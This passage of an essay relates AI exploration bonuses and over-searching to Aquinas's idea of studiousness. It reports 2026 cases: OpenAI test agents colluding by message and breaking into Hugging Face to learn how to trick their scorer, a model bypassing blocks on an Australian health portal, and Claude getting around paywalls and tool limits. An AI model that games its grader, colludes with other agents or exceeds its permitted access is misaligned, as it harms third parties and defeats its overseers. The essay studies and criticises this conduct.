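In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reward a solution's novelty only if its answer is correct. A program converts each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with earlier solutions to the same problem. The bonus is larger the less the solution resembles the most similar earlier one. The method also restarts hard problems from promising half-finished solutions. The researchers kept that part the same and varied the weight of the novelty bonus, testing a model with 1.7 billion parameters on six sets of problems.

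| Weight of the novelty bonus | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The model did worse with a novelty weight of 5 than with no novelty bonus, even though it earned nothing for a novel wrong answer. A simplified example suggests how this could happen. Suppose a familiar method solves a problem nine times in ten and has a novelty of 0, while an unusual method solves it three times in ten and has a novelty of 0.5. At a weight of 1, the familiar method earns 0.9 on average and the unusual one earns 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. At a weight of 5, the familiar method still earns 0.9 but the unusual one earns 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, so training favours the method that usually fails, although the designers added the bonus to help the model solve more problems.

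*Count Counts* (2025) revives counting in another form and faces the same danger. It warns that a bonus spread over too much of a solution invites "aimless exploration", so its method keeps only the strongest signals in each solution, discards isolated ones, and scales down what is left so that it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

Developers also use a simpler bonus that rewards entropy, or randomness, in the model's choice of each next word. The bonus is hard to set because, according to *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), a small weight barely makes the model explore, while a large one can leave it choosing words almost at random. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a low weight made no visible difference to a language-model agent, and a weight of 0.1 made it write incoherently. In *POPE* (2026), a model was trained on problems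 that it could seldom solve. An entropy bonus made its choice of words more and more random early in training, and the model never recovered.

This last bonus has little to do with curiosity. A student who fills in an exam at random gives varied answers, but she isn't trying to find anything out. Even the bonus for surprise depends on how unusual the model's own sentences are, so the model can earn it without learning anything about the world. The researchers call both kinds of bonus "exploration", which is accurate enough when the aim is to train a model to solve problems. But these models are much weaker examples of a desire to know than the agents in the mazes.

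### Language models that look things up

A language model with a search tool gathers information about the world, and developers can reward the gathering itself. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent answered questions by retrieving paragraphs and earned 1 point for a correct answer. A second version also earned 0.1 for finding a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The version without this bonus expanded the range of questions it could answer by more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a hardware problem stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, but the bonus didn't seem to be necessary. The model had already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches for each problem before this training began, which left little for a novelty bonus to add.

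In another design, looking things up is only a means to an end. The phone-operating agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) consults outside sources when it is uncertain how an unfamiliar app works, then writes a card about the app so that it will be less uncertain next time. Its designers call this curiosity, although the agent gets no reward for the knowledge.

Most search tools let the model decide when to search, and models often search when searching can't help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, collected 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of these are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a mistake ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave something out, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia means the country or the American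 state. The researchers matched each kind with answerable questions of similar length and subject. They gave all the questions to nine models, once without a search tool and once with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. The right response to an unanswerable question was to say so, express doubt or ask what the person meant.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
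| Correct responses to unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Computing cost per correct response (in tokens, or pieces of words) | 382 | 765 |

Search helped the models on answerable questions but hurt them on unanswerable ones. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the harm. Its score on unanswerable questions fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent, while no other model lost as many as six points and one gained slightly. The finding that search doubles the cost holds more generally. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at stopping a search at the right point.

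One model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was tested with search limits from zero to nineteen. Its answers improved most with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, but its handling of unanswerable questions got steadily worse as the limit rose. Making the same model reason for longer had a similar result. Each correct response cost almost three times as much at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest, while overall accuracy went from 60.4 to 60.0 per cent.

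This case resembles overreach more closely than the grid of random dots does, because the models do fall into error. Nobody can know yet who won the 2030 World Cup, but a model that keeps searching for the winner will eventually find a page that seems to support an answer. Xie and colleagues found that when the search results for an unanswerable question contained only such pages, models responded correctly less than 20 per cent of the time. When the results contained only signs that the question had no answer, models responded correctly about 90 per cent of the time or more. But only 13 to 22 per cent of the pages found by the searches gave such signs. People write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows, so a longer search tends to find more pages that seem to support an answer.

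The same test also contains evidence of too little study. Without a search tool, the models gave wrong answers or none to many questions they could have answered with one. A model that had the tool but relied on its memory instead would lose the same 13 points. It would be like the tired physician who doesn't open his patient's test results.

Making a model more willing to decline unanswerable questions can also make it give up on answerable ones, though it doesn't always. Xie and colleagues told the models that declining to answer was acceptable. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B's score on the unanswerable questions rose from 48.5 to 65.7 per cent, but its score on the answerable ones fell from 71.3 to 65.8 per cent because it gave up on some that it could have answered. A large Qwen model improved from 52.5 to 68.8 per cent on the unanswerable questions and did no worse on the answerable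 ones.

Xie and colleagues tried only remedies that need no further training, and concluded that none of them made models search rationally. Developers could also penalise a model for each search during training, and the study's figures give a rough idea of how large the penalty could be. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the search tool added about 0.13 points on the average answerable question. With a penalty of 0.01 points, a model that made all ten searches would lose 0.1 points, which is less than the tool adds on average. With a penalty of 0.2, a single search would lose more points than the tool adds on average, and training would push the model towards answering from memory unless it learned to recognise the questions on which a search has a high value of information.

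Such a penalty would limit how much a model searches, but it would be no larger for a page from someone's diary than for a page from an encyclopaedia.

### Why the motives remain unclear

The experiments establish that the agent earned rewards for surprise and that it stays in front of the television, but not that it loves surprise. It may have learned to seek out changing pictures, or simply to press the channel button, because either habit would have earned the same reward during training.

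In the design that Burda and colleagues used, the agent chooses its actions based on the images on the screen. It cannot observe its own prediction error, which serves only as a reward that adjusts the agent during training. Once training stops, the error no longer affects the agent, so it can no longer become bored. If the agent has an appetite for novelty in Aquinas's sense, much of that appetite belongs to the training process. A studious person, by contrast, keeps her restraint in situations that no teacher has prepared her for.

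There are even more possible explanations for a language model's behaviour. A model may search for the winner of a future World Cup because training has made searching a habit, because it takes every question as a demand for an answer, or because it wrongly expects to find one. Some of Xie's results favour habit. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same unanswerable question at the end of different conversations, it was more likely to attempt an answer after a series of answerable questions, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. A strong desire to know who will win the World Cup shouldn't depend much on whether the earlier questions were answerable. But telling models that they could decline also changed what they did, which suggests that some of them had understood the task as requiring an answer.

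Several of the faults Aquinas describes depend on purpose, so counting searches can't detect them. A locksmith and a would-be burglar might read the same books for the same number of hours. To learn more about a model's purpose, researchers would have to change only what the information is useful for. They could tell the model halfway through a search that someone else has already answered the question. If it stopped, that would suggest it had been searching in order to get the question answered. If it continued, they would still have to find out whether it valued the information or was only repeating what it usually does.

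## Observed cases: information taken by AI agents and by their makers

Several cases came to light in 2026 in which AI agents took information they had no permission to take. Nobody can run a controlled test during a break-in, but recent models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can later read the reason an agent gave for looking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test measured how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone in.

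OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been leaving each other messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data.

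The agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. The investigators had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

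| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

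In Aquinas's terms, the agents that studied the scorer had a harmful aim, because they wanted to learn how to pass off a failure as a success, like the people in Jeremiah who taught their tongues to speak lies. They also learned from a forbidden source, and some recognised this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems.

The information the agents wanted would have been useless to them. It seemed valuable only because they feared a check that OpenAI had never set up. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the proof it had already worked out. The agents mostly failed to consider the harm they did to Hugging Face.

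### Reward, persistence or curiosity

OpenAI attributes the break-in to persistence combined with reward hacking. The agent watching the noisy television was a simple case of reward hacking. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the discussions. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for getting answers from off-limits places, and that they had done so more often as training went on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also describes the case as an extended form of reward hacking.

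This explanation is compatible with a harmful aim. Aquinas's covetous man studies business because he craves gain, and an agent might likewise study the scorer because it is after a high score. It would still be studying in order to cheat. But if training had left the agents with only a habit of probing whatever was within reach, "harmful aim" would be the wrong name, because they would not have been probing in order to cheat. Using a forbidden source is a fault on either reading, because that fault depends on whose data it was.

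The agents' behaviour could also be explained by either reward-seeking or persistence at the task. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. An agent that only wanted to finish its task would have little use for knowing how its work would be scored, so the interest in the scorer favours the reward explanation.

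Reward doesn't explain everything, though. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but at least one still had a very large budget left. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and the effects of that training may have carried over.

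As for persistence, it belongs to studiousness only together with restraint, which few of these agents showed.

There is some evidence that agents were interested in knowledge for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. The model counted exploration among the reasons of 44 agents, and one agent, in the investigators' paraphrase, decided to do some work for another partly for its "intellectual value". But one leading agent seems to have wanted information as a means to an end. It had others search Hugging Face for a connection to the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the record of that agent ends soon afterwards and the agent may have run out of budget.

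Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that saw what another agent was doing, judged it malicious and declined to take part. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active in the discussions when the attack began soon joined it. One of them gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Other agents had scruples that are hard to reconcile. One asked whether it could email the owner of some private data to request access. Another, which had taken a leading part in the break-in, vetoed the idea as manipulative. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

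### A health portal and data behind a fee

In a smaller case from June 2026, the people who set the task had better motives. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an OpenAI research team had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around the blocks, opened both public and non-public files, and wrote its own files to the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI told the government almost three months later, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

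The harm seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. A government taskforce is investigating whether anyone broke the law.

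The fault here lies almost entirely in using a forbidden source. Spending on medicine is a proper subject for research, and nothing suggests that the model meant to misuse the figures or embarrass anyone. The case resembles that of the agent that opens a woman's diary and reads only the line it needs. A human researcher who met the same blocks could have written to the agency to ask for the files. Albanese described the model's actions but not what it wrote while carrying them out, so any account of its motive is a guess from its behaviour.

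Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar conduct by the company's model, Claude. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and in others it bypassed the limits of its own web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and it doesn't name the organisations, partly because doing so could expose weaknesses in their systems.

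Data behind a fee is an unusual kind of forbidden source, because the owner will share it with anyone who pays. Someone who sneaks into a museum without paying may only want to admire the paintings, but still has no right to be there. Submitting a form, by contrast, isn't in itself a way of learning anything, so that case may have little to do with the desire to know.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

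Each of these cases became public because a company disclosed it to someone. Companies seldom publish searches in which a model stopped when it was blocked, so we can't tell from these cases how often models behave this way. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about what to write, though they stand by their conclusions.

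OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read came from its final week. The inquiry didn't cover a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The evidence about motives comes from what the agents wrote, but a model can write down a reason that fits its action without having acted for that reason. The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they had no time to check in detail how it sorted the motives.

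There was no proper comparison group either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators saw the records of about 1,300, nearly all of which OpenAI had chosen because they had used the message board. An agent that recognised its task as impossible and honestly gave up would probably not be among them. The closest thing to a comparison is a later experiment in which OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and software of its public products. Their tendency to break into other systems during the test could then fall more than a hundredfold. This is good news for customers, but it also means that the July figures are a poor guide to how agents behave elsewhere.

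### Pirated books and unwilling websites

AI companies also take information that its owners haven't offered them. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, and some developers have taken books from pirate libraries. American courts have mostly treated this as a question of *fair use*, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. As of early November 2026, the courts hadn't settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

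In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The case settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). Developers also rely on *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same month as *Bartz*, but each ruling depended on the evidence before that court (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

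The first appeals court ruling went against a developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, which had used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to develop a search tool. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning also threatens chatbot makers. That may be premature, since the court explicitly said the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

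The dispute over sources is now before a court in New York, where copyright owners are suing OpenAI. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) supports the developers' defence. He argues that training uses books in a profoundly different way from reading them, and that nobody could license text on the scale of the internet. He says that taking material from "unsavory sources" matters only as part of the question of market harm. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies in its brief that a working market for such licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against a developer.

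Much as Aquinas would, Alsup allows the learning but condemns the way the company got the books. If Sag is right, the source of a copy would not matter in itself, and a pirated copy would count against a developer only if it reduced the author's sales. Aquinas could not accept that as a moral rule, because he faults people who consult demons whether or not anyone loses by it. But Sag is interpreting a statute, so he could still think that a company ought to have bought the books.

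In a more recent lawsuit, filed in October 2026, Canadian news publishers accuse Anthropic of getting past technical protections on websites, as Mills reports. No court has ruled on the accusation. If it is true, Anthropic deliberately did something close to what it calls an unintended action when Claude does it.

Griffiths criticizes copyright, so he might defend the copying. But he would presumably question a company that copied other people's books and then kept the resulting model to itself.

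Fault is easier to assign when the makers take the information than when the agents do, because a model doesn't choose what it is trained on. If the books used for training were stolen, the people who decided to use them are responsible, and Aquinas's terms apply to them in their ordinary sense.

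## What would make a machine's search for knowledge well ordered

When an AI agent opens a file it has no right to open, people can hold its makers responsible, but they may also wonder whether a better agent would have left the file alone. Could a machine be studious, or could it only act as a studious person would? The answer affects what engineers should try to build and whom to blame when the machine fails.

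### Whether a machine can be studious

Tabaczek starts with a deliberately minimal definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power in a way that improves the agent. A machine might meet this definition. His example is a program that corrects text using a dictionary and, as it learns, begins to look for words the dictionary lacks and to use those too. Its constructor sets its goal, but the definition allows that.

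The definition doesn't distinguish studiousness from the vice of curiosity, since a program that starts looking things up without instructions could be developing either. A burglar's skill with locks is also stable and reliable, and it makes him better at what he does. A useful definition also has to include the disposition's purpose.

Tabaczek's doubts about machine virtue come from Aquinas's full definition of virtue. In that definition, human virtue belongs to a rational soul, which is immaterial, while a machine is an assembly of parts and gets its goals from outside. Moral virtue also involves the emotions, which machines presumably lack, and it serves a life directed towards the vision of God. The point about emotions matters less for studiousness than for courage, because Aquinas counts knowledge among the goods that the will seeks and the senses can't perceive. Tabaczek also grants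 in a note that someone could call an angel virtuous, even though Aquinas's angels have no bodies.

*How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* reaches a similar conclusion about a proposed program that would question people about their moral dilemmas, as Socrates might. Xu argues that virtue needs a mind with a will, which the program lacks, and that virtue must lead towards God as its ultimate end, whereas the program's purposes come from its designers. Xu also argues that God gives people some virtues directly, such as charity, and that no human standard can measure these, while a program runs on measurable models. This last argument doesn't affect studiousness as an ordinary habit, since Aquinas also recognises virtues that people acquire by practice. The first two do, but only for readers who accept Aquinas's account of the mind or of its end.

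Tabaczek also mentions a distinction that doesn't depend on theology, between acting *from* virtue and acting *in accordance with* it. Aristotle says that a person acts from virtue only if she knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and has a firm character. Acting in accordance with virtue requires only the right action, and one right action is little evidence of virtue. Rusnak and Seals (2025) point out in *EudAImonia* that even an algorithm picked at random could save a baby's life if it had only two options. A firm character is the easiest of Aristotle's conditions to test in a machine, because researchers can change the machine's circumstances and see whether it still behaves the same way.

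In the part of the *Summa* on choice, Aquinas considers an objection about a hound whose search looks intelligent. The hound has chased a stag to a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs the first two roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way. A decision theorist would approve, since a third sniff wouldn't change where the hound runs. Aquinas replies that the hound neither reasons nor chooses. He compares it to an arrow, which flies straight because an archer aimed it, and to clocks and other machines, which move in an orderly way because of the reason of the people who made them. He thinks animals similarly follow an order that comes from God. On this view, a machine could search in perfect order without being studious, and the credit for that order would go to its maker.

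### What follows if the virtue belongs to people

Xu says designers and users can give a machine "delegated virtues". A person can delegate a decision to someone who shares her values, or give instructions detailed enough to cover every situation. Xu places AI in the second category.

This fits a clock better than a language model, because a clockmaker knows what each wheel does. Rusnak and Seals explain that a traditional program depends on the programmer's foresight, whereas a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to break into Hugging Face. A developer is therefore more like a dog trainer, who is responsible for what she rewarded and where she let the dog run loose, even if she didn't expect it to bite.

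If the virtue belongs to people, the faults of purpose do too. A manager who has an agent search a nurse's messages for something to discredit her is prying, and the agent is his instrument. Aquinas's list is less helpful when nobody wanted the agent to do what it did, because most of the list concerns what inquirers want. OpenAI's researchers had no desire to know Hugging Face's secrets. Their fault, if they had one, was a lack of foresight, which Aquinas would discuss under prudence.

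A machine's search can also be orderly when nobody involved is virtuous. Suppose a company protects patients' records only because it fears a fine. The patients get the same protection a conscientious company would give them, but it may disappear if the government abolishes the fine. The makers' motives matter partly because they affect how long a safeguard lasts.

### Training a lasting disposition

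Engineers could still try to give a machine a lasting tendency to act as a studious person would. Berberich and Diepold see a natural fit between virtue ethics and reinforcement learning, because learning is central to both. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to relying on rules alone, since engineers must write them in advance and the rules often fail in new or ambiguous situations. They also object to combining every value in one reward, because a high score for speed can then hide a low score for honesty, and an agent may raise the total without doing what the designers wanted.

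One proposal treats virtues as dispositions that persist when the agent's incentives or partners change. A researcher could train an agent to ask before opening a private file, then test whether it still asks when the file is more valuable or when its partner opens such files freely.

One method they discuss, which *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) also describes, compares the agent's behaviour with a template of virtuous behaviour:

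objective = expected reward − λ × L

L is the average squared difference between the agent's and the template's probabilities of taking each action, and λ is the weight of this penalty. Researchers tried the method in a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the player inspects travellers' documents at a border. The larger they made λ, the more often the agent took the virtuous action.

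Under the formula, a heavier penalty makes a forbidden act rarer but never rules it out. Suppose an agent can either open a private file or ask permission, the agent in the template always asks, and opening the file earns 1 extra point. If the agent opens the file with probability p, it gets p − λp², which is highest when p = 1/(2λ). With λ at 1, the agent opens half of all such files. With λ at 10 it opens 5 per cent, and with λ at 100 it opens 0.5 per cent, or 50 files out of 10,000.

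Ghasemi and Crowley would therefore begin with a "deontic guard", a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent compares the rest. They offer it as part of a conceptual framework and report no tests of it. They also leave open whether training must eventually turn all moral guidance into a single reward. If it must, a large enough reward could again outweigh the penalty for opening the forbidden file. Engineers would then have a good reason to place some limits outside the agent, in the system that stores the files. They would also need to train the agent to respect those limits, since OpenAI's agents got past another company's security.

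### Six requirements

Each of the faults that Aquinas describes suggests a requirement that engineers and users could try to meet.

| Fault | Requirement | Technical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | State a purpose for each inquiry | A recorded reason that someone can check before the search |
| Neglected duty | Rank the task above side inquiries | Separate scores, so that novelty can't make up for a worse result |
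| Forbidden source | Treat permission as a hard limit | Access controls that remove the option, whatever it would be worth |
| Missing end | Stop when more information would not change the decision | A minimum value of information for any further search |
| Overreach | Admit what the agent can't find out | "Cannot tell" as an acceptable answer, with the reason |
| Prying | Use no more personal data than the task needs | Totals or code numbers in place of names |

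The match with Aquinas is inexact in places. Stating a purpose also partly makes up for the missing end, because an agent can't judge whether it knows enough unless it knows what the knowledge is for. The rule on personal data is stricter than Aquinas's rule against prying because it applies even to an agent that means no harm, as it would to the nurse who opened her schoolmate's record.

### An agent investigating hospital infections

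Suppose a surgical ward averages four bloodstream infections a month. In May it has eleven, and the doctor in charge of infection control asks an AI agent why. The agent is allowed to read laboratory results, cleaning records, purchasing records and staff rosters, all with code numbers in place of names, but not staff health files or private messages.

The doctor's question has no natural end, because there is always more to learn about why infections happen. So she adds a purpose, to decide what to change on the ward so that fewer patients fall ill. The agent can now judge whether any record might affect that decision. If she had asked it to find out who was to blame for the infections, it could have read the same records but looked for something quite different.

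The agent first has to consider whether the rise has a cause at all. If infections occur independently, a ward that averages four a month will have eleven or more in about 3 months out of 1,000. A hospital with thirty such wards should expect about one such month a year by chance. An agent that looked only at the totals could not tell whether this was one of them. But the laboratory has recorded which strain of bacterium each patient had, and this takes a minute to look up. Nine of the eleven patients had the same unusual strain, so chance is a poor explanation.

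From the permitted records, the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the cause is a new brand of catheter, 30 per cent that it is a new cleaning contractor, and 10 per cent that a staff member is carrying the bacterium. Suppose the ward can make only one change a month, and choosing the wrong one means seven more infections. If the doctor replaces the catheters now, she should expect 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 extra infections.

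A second ward uses the same catheters but has different cleaners and staff. If its infections have risen too, the catheters are the cause. If they haven't, the contractor becomes the most likely cause, at 75 per cent, and the expected number of extra infections is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75. The chance of finding no rise is 40 per cent, so checking first reduces the doctor's expected total by 2.1 infections, from 2.8 to 0.7, and the agent should check. It finds no rise on the second ward.

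The rosters might help with the remaining question. By comparing shifts with the dates of infections, the agent could find that one member of staff had been on duty before nearly every infection. It would then have learned something about that person's health from files it was allowed to read. Access controls can't prevent this, because they apply to files and not to what the agent works out from them. But at this stage the doctor only needs to know whether anyone's shifts fit the pattern, not whose. A separate program could make the comparison and return yes or no. Suppose it finds no clear pattern, which leaves the odds at 75 to 25.

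The staff health files might now settle the matter. If they did, they would prevent an expected 1.75 infections. If the designers had set the penalty for opening the files at one infection, the agent would open them. With a penalty of two, it would leave them closed here but would open them on a ward where the wrong choice meant more than eight extra infections. Under a hard limit, the agent can't open them, however many infections that would prevent. It instead tells the doctor that it can't rule out a carrier and that the hospital's staff health service could offer tests. That service is in the position Aquinas requires of those who look into another person's affairs, and it can explain to the staff why it is asking.

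Meanwhile the agent has noticed that the strain carries a rare antibiotic resistance gene. It could report to the doctor at noon and ignore the gene, report at noon with a short note about the gene, or compare the gene with published genomes and report tomorrow. Suppose the designers score each plan for the task and for novelty, then add the task score to half the novelty score.

| Plan | Task | Novelty | Task + 0.5 × novelty |
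|---|---|---|---|
| Report at noon | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Report at noon with a note | 0.89 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| Study the gene first | 0.60 | 3 | 2.10 |

If the agent maximises the combined score, it studies the gene while patients wait. If it always puts the task first, it ignores the gene to gain 0.01 on the task score. A better rule is to choose the most informative plan among those whose task score is within, say, 0.02 of the best, which here is the plan with the note. The note may also matter more than its score reflects. If the gene makes the ward's usual antibiotic useless, the patients' doctors need to know at once, although the stated purpose covered only changes to the ward. A person who reads the note can see this even if the agent missed it.

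The agent recommends replacing the cleaning contractor and offering staff tests. It could go on checking, because almost any record has some small chance of changing the recommendation, just as the agent with 32 paperclips could always count them again. The doctor has therefore told it to skip any search that it expects to prevent less than a tenth of an infection. A search with a 1 per cent chance of preventing seven infections would prevent 0.07 infections on average, so the agent stops. It adds in its report that nobody can now tell how the strain first reached the ward, because nobody took samples in April.

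### What developers write

Several AI developers now publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the Model Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

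Much of this would support the hospital agent's conduct. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of, which matches the requirement to admit what it can't find out. Harm minimisation includes respecting firm safety boundaries, so there are at least some limits the model may not trade for information. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms, such as the one that would keep a nurse out of her schoolmate's record. To support human agency, the model should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, as the agent does when it leaves the question of staff tests to the doctor. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should make errors and risks visible and shouldn't evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, as an agent that wanted only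 information would have reason to do.

On scope, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working on a vague instruction should fill in the details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) also recommended staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. These are sensible rules for what an agent does while it works, but an agent can wrong someone by reading a file without changing anything in the world, as the hospital agent could by reading every staff health file.

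The new version has a section on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations and material from tools. According to Newsroom America, it explains how this material should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The section therefore bears on privacy mainly in how the model uses information it already has. Studiousness concerns the earlier decision whether to look for the information at all. None of the five values specifically covers that decision or when to stop looking, although faithfulness to the doctor's intent would rule out a long detour through published genomes.

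OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic has also moved this way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company's January 2026 constitution, which shapes how Claude behaves, aims to teach the model how to think as well as what to do. Rusnak and Seals would welcome the change, since they argue that rules multiply and contradict each other, and that only prudence can identify what matters in a particular case.

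However, judgement is hard to teach from easy examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several reasons support the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do when reasons conflict. They conflict in the case of the staff health files, because opening the files might save patients but would wrong the staff. Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

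### Whether the requirements would block discovery

A scientist could object that discoveries often begin with a distraction. The resistance gene might turn out to matter more than the ward's infections, and an agent that always returned to its task would never find out. The note partly answers this objection because it passes the question to someone who can decide whether to pursue it. The microbiologist could then assign another agent to find out what the gene does. The requirements allow this and forbid only putting the gene ahead of the patients without asking anyone.

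The six requirements suit an agent with a specific task better than one doing basic science, where the requirement to stop is harder to apply. The doctor has a decision to make, so the agent can tell when further reading wouldn't affect it. A microbiologist who wants to understand a gene may have no decision to make, so the limit has to come from something else, such as a budget or other work she has to do.

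Hard limits can also lead to deaths. If a member of staff is carrying the bacterium and nobody acts on the agent's advice, seven more patients may fall ill even though the answer is in a file. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas is less strict about other people's belongings, and says that a person in urgent danger may take someone else's property if there is no other remedy. A defender of the agent could argue that a ward full of infections is such a danger.

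In this case there is another remedy, because the hospital can test its staff. Where no other remedy exists, a hospital could let a doctor open the files in an emergency and record that she did so. The agent shouldn't be able to declare the emergency itself. The agents in the Hugging Face case convinced themselves that they had to get past a check that didn't exist, and an agent that may break a limit whenever the need seems great enough is still only weighing the limit against the need.

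Ghasemi and Crowley accept that moral training may make an agent less competent at its task. They describe the weight λ as a way to adjust the balance between virtue and competence, and want researchers to measure how much each increase in virtue reduces performance, speed of learning and safe exploration. Nobody has measured this for the six requirements.

### Whether an agent could meet them without being well ordered

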